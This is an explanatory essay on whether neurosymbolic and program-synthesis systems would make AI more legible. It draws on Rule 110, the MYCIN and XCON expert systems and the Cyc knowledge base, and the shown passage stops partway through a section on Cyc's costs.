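# Neurosymbolic and program-synthesis successors to deep learning, and whether they would make AI more legible

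## What counts as a symbolic successor, and what makes a system legible

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, underlies almost every well-known AI system of the 2020s. Neurosymbolic AI combines these networks with symbolic systems, which represent knowledge or procedures as discrete expressions (such as rules, logic or code) that are used in defined ways. Program synthesis, a related field, is the automatic search for a program that meets a precise specification or fits a set of examples. Some researchers expect later AI systems to come from these two fields, and others hope they will, partly for safety reasons. Nobody can currently read a large network the way an engineer reads source code, and a system built from programs and proofs might be easier to understand and check. Whether it would be depends on the kind of system and on what "understand" means.

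### Weights, rules, programs and proofs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights A, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to each result, so the next layer receives f(Ax + b). Training repeatedly adjusts A and b until the network's final output is close to the expected output on a set of examples. Everything the network learns is stored in those numbers. *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024), a perspective piece on combining the two kinds of AI, notes that the arithmetic is easy to follow but the individual weights are nearly impossible to interpret, and that large language models have up to a trillion of them. Platzer gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into rain and no rain. If all the rainy training pictures were taken at night and all the dry ones in daylight, the network may classify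 every one correctly by detecting darkness instead of rain, and looking at individual weights would not reveal the mistake.

For contrast, Platzer gives the formula (rain → wet) ∧ ¬wet → ¬rain, which says that if rain makes the road wet and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. Each symbol has its own meaning, the meaning of the whole follows from the parts, and the inference holds regardless of what exactly "rain" means. A formal proof is a sequence of such inferences, each justified by a stated rule, and a reader or a small program can check them one at a time. A program also consists of parts with defined effects, but it specifies a procedure for turning an input into an output. None of these can observe that the road is dry, so Platzer leaves that to a neural network that classifies images. This is the usual reason for combining symbolic and neural methods.

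*Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), the standard survey of programs that combine neural and symbolic components, distinguishes the components by how they are specified. A symbolic component has a symbolic implementation, or at least a partial symbolic specification of what it does, while a neural component is a trainable black box with no such specification given in advance. In ordinary programming, a component's output must also meet the requirements of the component that receives it, but the layers of a neural network have no such requirements.

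### Four arrangements

**A neural producer with a symbolic product.** The producer is the system that writes or searches for an artefact, and the product is the resulting artefact. NEAR, a method from 2020, searches for short programs that classify animal behaviour, using neural networks as stand-ins for sets of candidate programs. One program it found uses distances and accelerations to classify whether two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. FunSearch has the same arrangement, with a large language model directing an evolutionary search over programs.

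**Neural perception feeding a symbolic reasoner.** Here the network stays in the finished system. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe Houdini, which trains a small network to detect digits in images and later reuses it inside a program that counts how often a given digit appears in a list of images. The counting is ordinary code, but if the detector mistakes a 7 for a 1, that error carries over into the count.

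**A symbolic structure can be built into a network or recovered from one.** In 1990, researchers built knowledge-based neural networks by compiling hand-written rules into a network and then refining it with data. Others soon extracted rules from trained networks. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) treats translating in both directions between rules and networks as the core of the field. He asks that anyone who extracts a symbolic description measure its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network's behaviour. He also calls extraction from networks the size of large language models daunting, "if not impossible".

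Some program learners have no neural part. Top-down enumerative search starts from the top symbol of a programming language's grammar and applies the grammar's rules until it has complete programs, while automatic deduction discards branches that provably cannot meet the specification. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025), an update by the survey's lead author, explains that few people now use these methods alone because they scale badly and help little when logical requirements do not tightly constrain the task.

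The limits of this category are less clear than the four headings suggest. d'Avila Garcez holds that a language model becomes neurosymbolic once another system manipulates its symbols or executes its code, and that merely taking in and putting out symbols is not enough. Chaudhuri likewise counts language-model agents that run the code they generate, analyse it and use the results to write more. By that standard, the coding agents already on the market are neurosymbolic, and part of the "successor" has arrived without replacing deep learning.

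### Four properties under one word

"Legible" here covers four properties. A system is *readable* if a person can follow what each line or rule means. It is *interpretable* if a person can predict what it will do and explain why it works. It is *verifiable* if someone can check, by proof or exhaustive test, that it has a stated property. It is *maintainable* if people can change it and foresee the effect.

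The dispute is mostly over interpretability. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The researchers applied this definition in a pilot study, measuring how accurately and quickly three participants answered 21 questions each. Participants had to assign a new image to one of two groups after seeing either all the images in the groups, a few typical ones, both typical and untypical ones, or a small random sample. The study is too small for its numbers to be relied on, but *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) still takes its definition as a starting point, alongside a more demanding one from other researchers that requires a human to be able to simulate the system's entire decision process internally.

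*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises a good objection to the test, which turns on whether the user may use a tool. If so, the user can run a second copy of the network, and every network becomes perfectly interpretable. If not, most of modern science fails the test, since nobody gets far in it without instruments. The most sensible repair is probably to emphasize "efficiently", so that the user may have pencil, paper and a calculator but has to reach the answer with clearly less work than running the system would take. The paper instead ties interpretability to the simplicity of a model's assumptions, provided that the output is computable for the inputs that matter. Simplicity and predictability usually go together, but a very small program can be simple without being at all predictable.

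### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. The automaton called Rule 110 has cells that are 0 or 1. As Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states it, a 0 becomes 1 wherever the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 wherever both its neighbours are 1. In the programming language Python:

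```
def step(row):
    new = row[:]
    for i in range(len(row)):
        left, right = row[i - 1], row[(i + 1) % len(row)]
        if row[i] == 0 and right == 1:
            new[i] = 1
        if row[i] == 1 and left == 1 and right == 1:
            new[i] = 0
    return new
```

(The code joins the ends of the row into a ring so that it fits in a computer's memory. The theorems below concern an infinite row.)

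A beginner can read the program in a minute and work out by hand that a single 1 grows into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

Predicting row one million is harder. *Determining a regular language by glider-based structures called phases fi_1* (2007) reports a result by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) explains that if parallel processors cannot fundamentally speed up such problems, as most computer scientists believe, then no method of prediction is qualitatively faster than computing each row from the one before. If so, the user in Kim's test can do no better than run the program.

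Running Rule 110 may not reveal its long-run behaviour either. Cook had earlier proved that it can emulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The starting row holds the machine's program and input, and *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that if the machine would halt on that input, the automaton settles into a pattern that repeats forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program halts, so none can decide what Rule 110 will eventually do. Someone who has watched a million rows without seeing a repetition cannot tell from them whether one will start in the next million.

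Some properties are nevertheless easy to verify. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* notes that Rule 110 never generates the sequence 01010. The proof is a finite check. Five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the row above, and none of the 128 possible patterns of those seven cells gives 01010. The sequence therefore cannot appear in any row after the first, including rows that nobody can predict.

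The example is most troubling for maintenance. Without the second `if` and its consequence, the program is trivial. A 1 never vanishes, and a cell is 1 after t steps exactly when it, or one of the t cells to its right, was 1 at the start. If an engineer maintaining this trivial program adds the two lines back, the edit is tiny and its effect on the next row is plain, but predicting its long-run effect involves all of the difficulty just described.

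Rule 110 is an extreme case, so we can't infer from it that short programs are generally like this. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* mentions a class of "quasi-linear" automata for which shortcuts exist, and the mouse classifier applies one fixed formula to each moment of a recording and then stops. Designers of program-synthesis systems can get predictability by restricting the language, for instance by forbidding open-ended loops, but this limits what the programs can express. Rule 110 does show that reading every line of a program doesn't guarantee the other three properties, which need their own evidence.

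### The case for expecting more legibility

Proponents such as Chaudhuri and colleagues write that neurosymbolic representations are "commonly, easier to interpret and formally verify than neural networks". They reason that a modular program, made of named parts with known meanings, is closer to what a human programmer would write, especially when the learning algorithm favours simple and mostly symbolic programs. Chaudhuri's update describes interpreting such a model as reading its code step by step.

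The survey's best illustration is a program for driving a simulated racing car, found by a method called PROPEL. Its accelerator controller uses two of the 29 available sensors. If the sensor for the car's position relative to the track axis reads between −0.011 and 0.011, a standard feedback controller aims for an engine-speed setting of 0.45; otherwise it aims for 0.39. The car therefore goes faster when it is in line with the track. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning could disagree with this policy or correct it.

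The mouse program is a harder test. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural baseline, so the readable form lost little accuracy. Chaudhuri interprets the program as labeling the mice as sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations differ little. But the program itself consists of weighted sums with fitted constants such as −.0007 and .0055. A reader can learn the general form of the rule from it but still has to do the arithmetic to predict a borderline case, and the code doesn't show why the constants have those values.

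The proponents have a stronger case on verification. Checking even simple properties of a deep network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and Chaudhuri reports that network verification has so far scaled only to fairly small models. Programs can be checked with software analysis tools developed over decades. They can also restrict what a network does. In one design that the 2021 survey describes, a neural controller proposes an action and a symbolic function computes the set of safe actions in the current situation. If the proposal is outside that set, the program substitutes an action from inside it, so the system takes a safe action whatever the network proposes. This works without anyone interpreting the network, but it requires a correct definition of "safe".

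The claim that these programs are interpretable rests more on assumption. PROPEL and its predecessor PIRL confine their programs to a small language which, in the survey's words, "is assumed to be restricted enough to ensure interpretability". *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) had already criticised the field for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and had asked whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. Size is the obvious reason to doubt that they are. Platzer, who is not sceptical of symbolic methods, calls their building blocks interpretable in principle, "although not necessarily at the full required scale". A two-branch rule for an accelerator is far smaller than the hundreds of rules in MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system, or a program with a million lines.

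All of these arguments concern the product. The networks that steered the search for the mouse program are as opaque as any others, however clear the program is. How much this matters depends on how the system is used. If people inspect a program once and then run it unchanged, its text fixes its behaviour, and they can largely ignore where it came from. But if the producer keeps writing new programs, as a coding agent does, each inspection covers only the program already written, and confidence in the next one has to come from knowledge of the producer. Assessing a proposed successor therefore means asking whether its product is legible, in which of the four senses and at what size, and whether its producer is legible too.

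## The rule-based systems MYCIN and XCON, 1972–1990

Expert systems are programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying handwritten rules, usually drawn from long sessions with specialists. Doctors and programmers, rather than an opaque model, wrote these rules, so expert systems are a good test of how legible a large symbolic program is in itself. Two of them are unusually well documented. Researchers at Stanford University began MYCIN in 1972 to advise doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON in its daily business to work out how to assemble the computers that customers had ordered.

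### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN's knowledge took the form of about 450 production rules, each of which pairs some conditions with a conclusion. Rule 037, slightly simplified, is typical:

```
IF    the organism is Gram-negative
AND   it is rod-shaped
AND   it can grow with or without oxygen
AND   the patient did not catch the infection in hospital
THEN  it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
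```

Gram-negative is one of the two main results of a standard staining test, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 means the conclusion is strongly supported but not certain.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and working back to the facts needed to reach it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the goal was to identify an organism from a patient's blood. Rule 003 could help only once MYCIN had the organism's category, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 037 could supply it. MYCIN had already established the rule's first three conditions, but no rule could determine the fourth, so it asked the doctor whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

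When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then printed Rule 037 in English, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. A second WHY brought up Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The HOW command worked in the opposite direction, tracing an established fact back to its source. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027, and for the Gram stain it cited the doctor's own answer to question 11.

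MYCIN produced these explanations by replaying a record of its reasoning. As it ran, it built a history tree in which each node held a goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The program could easily translate the rules into English because the rule authors used only 60 standard functions, each with a template whose blanks it could fill in. The facility grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team saw that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then turned it into WHY and HOW.

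A replay's great advantage as an explanation is that it cannot misreport which rules the program used. This mattered to doctors. When the Stanford group later surveyed 200 physicians, they rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

MYCIN also gave good advice. It went through several formal evaluations, including one in 1979 in which the judges did not know which therapy recommendations came from the program. According to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, MYCIN's creators demonstrated that it performed as well as experts in the field.

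### What GUIDON could not teach

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He was testing whether students could learn medicine from the rules, as they should if the rules held what the experts knew. He expected the engineering to be routine. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

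His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient younger than eight. Nobody could misread it, and WHY would display it perfectly. But nothing in MYCIN contained the reason for it, which Clancey sets out as a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → do not give the drug

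MYCIN's rules linked conditions to conclusions without recording the reasoning between them. The system could answer "Why did you rule out tetracycline?" by citing the rule, but it couldn't explain why the rule was right. Its rules were therefore only half interpretable, since they did well on prediction but badly on the reasons.

The missing reasons matter in practice as well as in teaching. The infection might kill a child and discoloured teeth will not, so a doctor who knows the reasons for the rule may decide to break it. A reader who has only the rule cannot tell when to do that. MYCIN also had no way to detect cases outside its rules. Clancey recalls an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the disease did not normally occur. Unusual winds had carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley, which a specialist could work out by understanding how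 infection spreads. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) make a related criticism, using MYCIN as their example, that the explicit rules in expert systems of this type often do not specify the limits of the knowledge in them.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reporting steps they normally took. It would therefore be unfair to blame the rule authors for simply leaving steps out. The chain of reasons is also hard to complete. Fully explaining how the drug binds to bone, for example, requires the theory of chemical bonding, which few doctors need. Clancey argues that an explanation has to connect with something the listener already understands, so the right amount of detail depends on the listener.

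A rule for interpreting protein in the spinal fluid shows that a text can be readable without being a usable explanation. The rule's table divides protein values into five ranges and gives separate numbers in each range for up to four types of infection (bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular). An expert summarised the table by saying that a value below 40 suggests a viral infection and a value above 100 suggests one of the other three. Asked to go further, the expert explained that low values point to an acute process and high values to a severe or long-lasting one. Someone would need to know that principle before changing a number in the table, but the table doesn't include it.

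Clancey considered rewriting the rules to follow the course of an infection step by step. He concluded that this would often make them worse at diagnosis, because a doctor usually cannot observe the intermediate steps and has to assume them. Experts go more directly from the data to the likely cause, and fall back on the mechanism when something looks odd. So rules that are good for reaching an answer may not explain it, even when people wrote them.

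### Strategy in the order of conditions

Some of what MYCIN's developers knew was recorded in the order of a rule's conditions, where a reader would not think to look for it. Rule 535 deals with alcoholic patients. Its conditions are, in order, that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. Although the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, in MYCIN it controlled which goals the program pursued first, and so which questions it asked.

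The age condition comes before alcoholism because there is no point in asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It is a filter based on a social fact, but it looks exactly like the medical conditions around it. (Cyc, a hand-written knowledge base begun in 1984, mainly collected everyday facts like this one.) The first three conditions are there instead to make MYCIN settle the general questions before the specific ones.

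Clancey recovered MYCIN's plan of diagnosis by tracing such dependencies through the whole rule base. The program first determined whether there was an infection, then which infection it was, and only later which bacteria the treatment should cover. This plan is sensible, and teachers of medicine explain it to students, but no rule contained it. The rule base did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

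Other orderings had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when somebody had entered them. It could therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. A student cannot tell from the text alone which orderings carry medical knowledge and which are accidental.

The same problem made maintenance harder. Clancey reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that people other than the original authors found the rule set difficult to modify. The meanings of terms had also drifted as the rule set grew. For example, "significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because each author needed only a link that produced the right result.

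### NEOMYCIN and Clancey's second thoughts

To repair MYCIN's rule base, Clancey reworked it as NEOMYCIN, a project under way by late 1979. NEOMYCIN separated the medical facts from the strategy for using them. A taxonomy arranged diseases and organisms into types and subtypes, and labels such as "cause", "subtype" and "unusual cause" showed how the facts were related. The strategy was written as meta-rules, which are rules about when to use other rules.

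MYCIN already allowed meta-rules, but they were about particular diseases. One recommended that, for a pelvic abscess, the program try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning Gram-positive rods. A reader had to guess the underlying principle, which is to consider common causes first. NEOMYCIN's meta-rules stated principles in general terms, for example that if a hypothesis has unusual causes, the program should pursue them. When the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the causes that the taxonomy labelled unusual and investigated each one. Developers could now change a strategy in one place instead of reordering many rules.

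The team needed many hours with the original authors to find out what the old rules were for. The new design also lost some of MYCIN's convenience, because a general meta-rule contains no medicine and a doctor learns little from reading it in English. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* acknowledges that useful explanations of NEOMYCIN required more than translating its rules. Diane Warner Hasling worked with Clancey on a separate facility for producing them.

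Twelve years after his original report, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, still defended separating strategy from medical facts, but had changed his mind about much else. As a young researcher he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought it more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three named doctors knew. He had once hoped that a principled design would stop meanings from drifting, but now believed that drift was inherent in how people extend a representation.

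He also saw a drawback in making everything explicit. For example, designers might replace the advice to ask general questions before detailed ones with the exact conditions under which it is useful, such as being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding. The program would then need more data to check those conditions every time, and it might fail to apply the advice where it would have helped.

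Clancey's most important revision was to his view of transparency. He came to agree that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on both the system and the practices of the people who use it, so the same rule base may be clear to one group and obscure to another. This fits his own evidence well, because the people who could modify MYCIN with confidence were mostly the ones who had written it. He wrote that if he could start again, he would challenge students to find real cases on which MYCIN failed and to explain why.

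### A rule that can be read alone but not judged alone

MYCIN's numbers raise a separate difficulty. Each is a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measures how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

Suppose x is 0.6 and y is 0.4. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty. The second closes 40 percent of that gap, adding 0.16, so the combined factor is 0.76. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, which is also 0.76.

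The formula ignores where the evidence came from. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* uses the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands. Three reports should be much more convincing than one if they are independent, but not if they all relied on the same telephone interview. The formula treats both situations the same way. In the case above, if the second piece of evidence only repeats the first, belief should stay at 0.6, but the formula still raises it to 0.76.

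This is a general problem with uncertain rules. Engineers valued rule-based systems for their modularity, but Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) argue in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that the word had been used for two properties. A rule base is *syntactically modular* if people can add or delete rules without rewriting the others, and the program still runs. It is *semantically modular* if the other rules also remain as valid as they were.

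Logical rules have both properties. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no further rule about lines will change that, except in the special case of a rule that contradicts it. Uncertain rules usually have only the syntactic property, as an example with two urns shows. The first urn contains one white ball and two black ones, and the second contains two white balls and one black one. A person draws two balls from one of the urns without seeing inside it or putting the first ball back. How strongly does a black ball on the second draw support the hypothesis that this is the first urn?

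How strongly a second black ball supports the hypothesis that the balls came from the first urn depends on the first draw. If the first ball was black, a second black ball proves the hypothesis, because the other urn had only one. If the first ball was white, the second is certain to be black if it comes from the first urn and has an even chance of being black if it comes from the other, so a black ball is only moderate support. Under the conversion from probabilities that Heckerman and Horvitz give, the certainty factor should be 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A rule of the form "if the second ball is black, then it is the first urn" can have only one certainty factor, so any value will sometimes be wrong.

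A burglar alarm is a more realistic example. A system might have a rule that an alarm indicates a burglary. If the owner hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, the alarm becomes weaker evidence of a burglary, even though the rule has not changed. Heckerman shows that adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary does not fix this, because the new rule would also apply when the alarm had never sounded. To get every case right, the system's author would need a rule for each combination of observations. Three observations require eight rules, and each additional observation doubles the number.

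So a doctor could read Rule 037 but could not judge from it alone whether 0.8 was the right number. Heckerman and Horvitz conclude that semantic modularity is rare in practice, and note that MYCIN's creators had conceded that many of their rules lacked it. Heckerman and Horvitz recommend network diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which others.

MYCIN gave expert-level advice with the flawed formula, so the errors cannot have ruined its prescriptions. Treatment probably tolerates such errors, since a drug that covers several likely bacteria may be right even when their estimated probabilities are wrong. The damage to legibility was more serious. Clancey found that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules also reflected how important it was not to overlook a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a reader could not check them simply by counting cases in hospital records.

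### XCON at 6,200 rules

XCON began as R1, a program by John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University. It took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer and produced a set of diagrams of the configured system (McDermott 1980, *R1*). Its rules contained enough knowledge of the task to build a single acceptable arrangement directly, without trying out several. XCON used forward chaining, the reverse of MYCIN's method. It started from the order, applied whichever rules matched the partly built configuration, and continued from the new state.

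Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. According to the notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved DEC about $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, and the savings are an estimate, but there is little doubt that DEC relied on the program.

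XCON grew because it was successful. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it reached 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Some of this turnover was unavoidable, since XCON configured DEC's computers and had to keep up with its products. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC was finding it harder and harder to change.

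XCON's rules were instructions to act, and a correct instruction can still cause trouble by acting at the wrong moment. Instead of calling one another by name, the rules changed a shared description of the configuration, and that description determined which rules could apply next. An engineer who edited one rule therefore had to think about every rule that might later match the altered description, and the text of the edited rule did not list them. The certainty-factor problem cannot be the main reason for this difficulty, because a component either fits in a cabinet or it does not, so configuring a computer does not require weighing uncertain evidence.

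Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, identify a second cause in large rule-based systems: nobody has properly specified what each rule is for. Clancey found something close to this in MYCIN. The remedy there was to ask the original authors of its 450 rules, which is much less practical with 6,200 rules, half of them changing every year.

DEC responded with RIME, a new rule-based language with its own programming method, and began writing XCON's successor in it. The company kept rules but changed how engineers wrote and organised them. Its stated goal was easier maintenance. Soloway and colleagues assessed the potential of this approach while the successor was still being written, so their paper is evidence of what DEC hoped to gain, not of how much easier the finished program was to change. DEC already had a working program written entirely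 in readable rules, yet it judged the maintenance problem serious enough to justify a new language and a rewrite.

### Audit trails and local corrections

A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could trace its conclusion back through each rule to the answers typed in at the start and find the exact step in dispute, such as a mistaken answer about the patient or a rule the doctor thought wrong. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for the treatment they give, so they benefited from being able to reject a recommendation for a specific reason. The system's developers used the same explanations to find faults in the rules.

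When they found a faulty rule, they could correct it immediately. The rules' syntactic modularity let them add a condition or delete a rule without rewriting the others. Davis pointed out that many rule-based systems keep behaving reasonably as someone removes rules one by one, whereas removing an arbitrary procedure from a conventional program will generally cripple it. The person making a correction still had to rerun old cases to see what else had changed. DEC maintained XCON this way for years, revising about half of its rules annually while the program continued to configure the company's computers.

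## Cyc and its hand-written knowledge base, 1984–2025

While MYCIN and XCON each covered one narrow field, Cyc was an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that people in all fields share. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and continued it from 1995 at his own company, Cycorp, until his death in 2023. Cyc eventually held about 30 million statements, nearly 5,000 times the number of rules in XCON, so it is a good test of how growth affects a symbolic system's legibility.

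### Why Lenat wanted common sense written down

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the project's original plan, started from two weaknesses of expert systems. They were brittle, meaning they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and they took a great deal of labour to build. People fall back on more general knowledge when they meet an unfamiliar problem, and Lenat wanted programs to do the same. His experience with EURISKO, an earlier program of his that made discoveries until its stock of heuristics ran out, had also led him in this direction.

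Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that a computer could not start out by learning common sense from reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so a program has to know something about police and demonstrators before it can understand either sentence. Writers also rarely state what everyone knows, such as that you have to be awake to eat.

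Lenat's solution was to write about a million such statements by hand and then let the system learn the rest by reading. He called this priming the pump, and recalled that he had thought it unlikely to succeed but saw no alternative.

Cyc's staff found the missing knowledge by studying what writers of ordinary sentences assume readers know. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". A staff member would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalise as far as possible, for instance to "animals have heads".

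### A rule and an argument

The staff wrote these statements, or assertions, in a logical language called CycL. With simplified names, the rule that people love their children looks roughly like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person)
       (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

The question marks indicate variables. In English, the rule is "If X is a person and X is a parent of Y, then X loves Y." Like MYCIN, Cyc can translate its rules into stilted but readable English by filling in templates.

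Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc uses such rules to infer that a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc first assumes that the person isn't smiling, then combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves this daughter. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she has taken her first step, which is a significant accomplishment. Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes people happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the person is smiling.

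Cyc answers "Why?" with the chain of steps and the source of every fact and rule used. Its explanations can go deeper than MYCIN's, which could not justify the tetracycline rule, because Cyc can also store the intermediate reasons as assertions if someone enters them.

Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default, so its argument supports the conclusion but does not prove it. The assertion that parents love their children, for example, has exceptions. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors, and they report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each of a hundred steps held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would hold only about 37 percent of the time. A reader could find every step of such an argument reasonable and still be wrong to believe the conclusion.

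Cyc originally attached a numeric certainty factor to each assertion, as MYCIN did. Lenat explains that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and that they start adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place just to make one rule override another. The team replaced most of the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion is likelier than another. Cyc now gathers arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc chooses the more specific argument and concludes that he speaks Basque. This is easier to follow than comparing 0.83 with 0.82, but it doesn't show how likely the winning argument is to be right.

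### Microtheories

One of Lenat's examples of common sense is "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts." This is false during heart surgery and in total darkness, when nobody can see noses. Cyc's developers at first put all assertions into one common pool, after removing as much of their context as possible. They later assigned each assertion to one or more explicit contexts, called microtheories. The assertions in a microtheory share a set of assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that the people involved are healthy and sighted. A microtheory about darkness can then include "You cannot see anything" without contradicting the assertion about noses. Separate contexts also let Cyc name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real world.

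Microtheories also keep assertions short, since an assertion in the microtheory for 2023 does not have to begin with "In the year 2023". Each microtheory inherits from more general ones, so the one for Canadian professional hockey draws on those for hockey, Canadian sports and professional sports. When a new assertion seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the author, who can often resolve the conflict by working out the context in which each is true.

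The drawback is that a reader can't judge an assertion without knowing which microtheory it belongs to and what that microtheory assumes and inherits. Cyc had hundreds of long-lived microtheories in 1995 and about 10,000 named ones in 2023. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research, quotes three outside researchers who used Cyc's research release and reported in 2010 that working out how its microtheories fitted together was "difficult, manual, and error prone". Even a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one.

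### The procedures behind the answers

Combining general statements step by step is far too slow when there are millions of them. Cyc's developers therefore separated the system's knowledge, which they wrote in CycL, from its reasoning, which they left to specialised procedures. Many of these procedures keep their own copy of some of the knowledge in a suitable form. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links from one location to the next. One of Cyc's procedures works out all such chains in advance, so it can look up the answer in a single step. Another recognises and balances chemical equations.

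According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc had 20 of these procedures by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The answer often became a new procedure. Clancey had noticed similar shortcuts in doctors' reasoning.

The general prover remained as a last resort, but Lenat reports in a footnote that it timed out on over a million queries in a row. The team quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

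This complicates the claim that Cyc can explain its answers, because a person who reads the CycL assertions does not see the code that decides how to use them. Lenat and Marcus nevertheless describe Cyc's record of each argument as complete and auditable. That record may well be enough for an argument that Cyc has found. If it includes the links behind any looked-up answer, a reader can check each step against the assertions without knowing how the code arrived at it.

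The record shows much less about what the search missed. If Cyc runs out of time in the Fred example before it finds the argument about Vitoria, it will answer that he speaks Spanish. Its explanation will be accurate and every statement in it true, but it won't show that a better argument existed. Lenat acknowledged in 1995 that the team had given up completeness, the guarantee that the system can derive everything that follows from its assertions. What Cyc finds depends on which procedures exist and how long they may run. Liu reports that a query had more than 150 adjustable settings and that Cycorp kept secret how it coordinated the procedures. Cyc's arguments are therefore fairly legible, but the system that searches for them is much less so.

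### Liu's verdict and the defence

*Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense* describes the project's 1990 goal of about 100 million axioms. By 1995, Lenat reported about a million, covering roughly 100,000 concepts, after 100 person-years of work. Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce.

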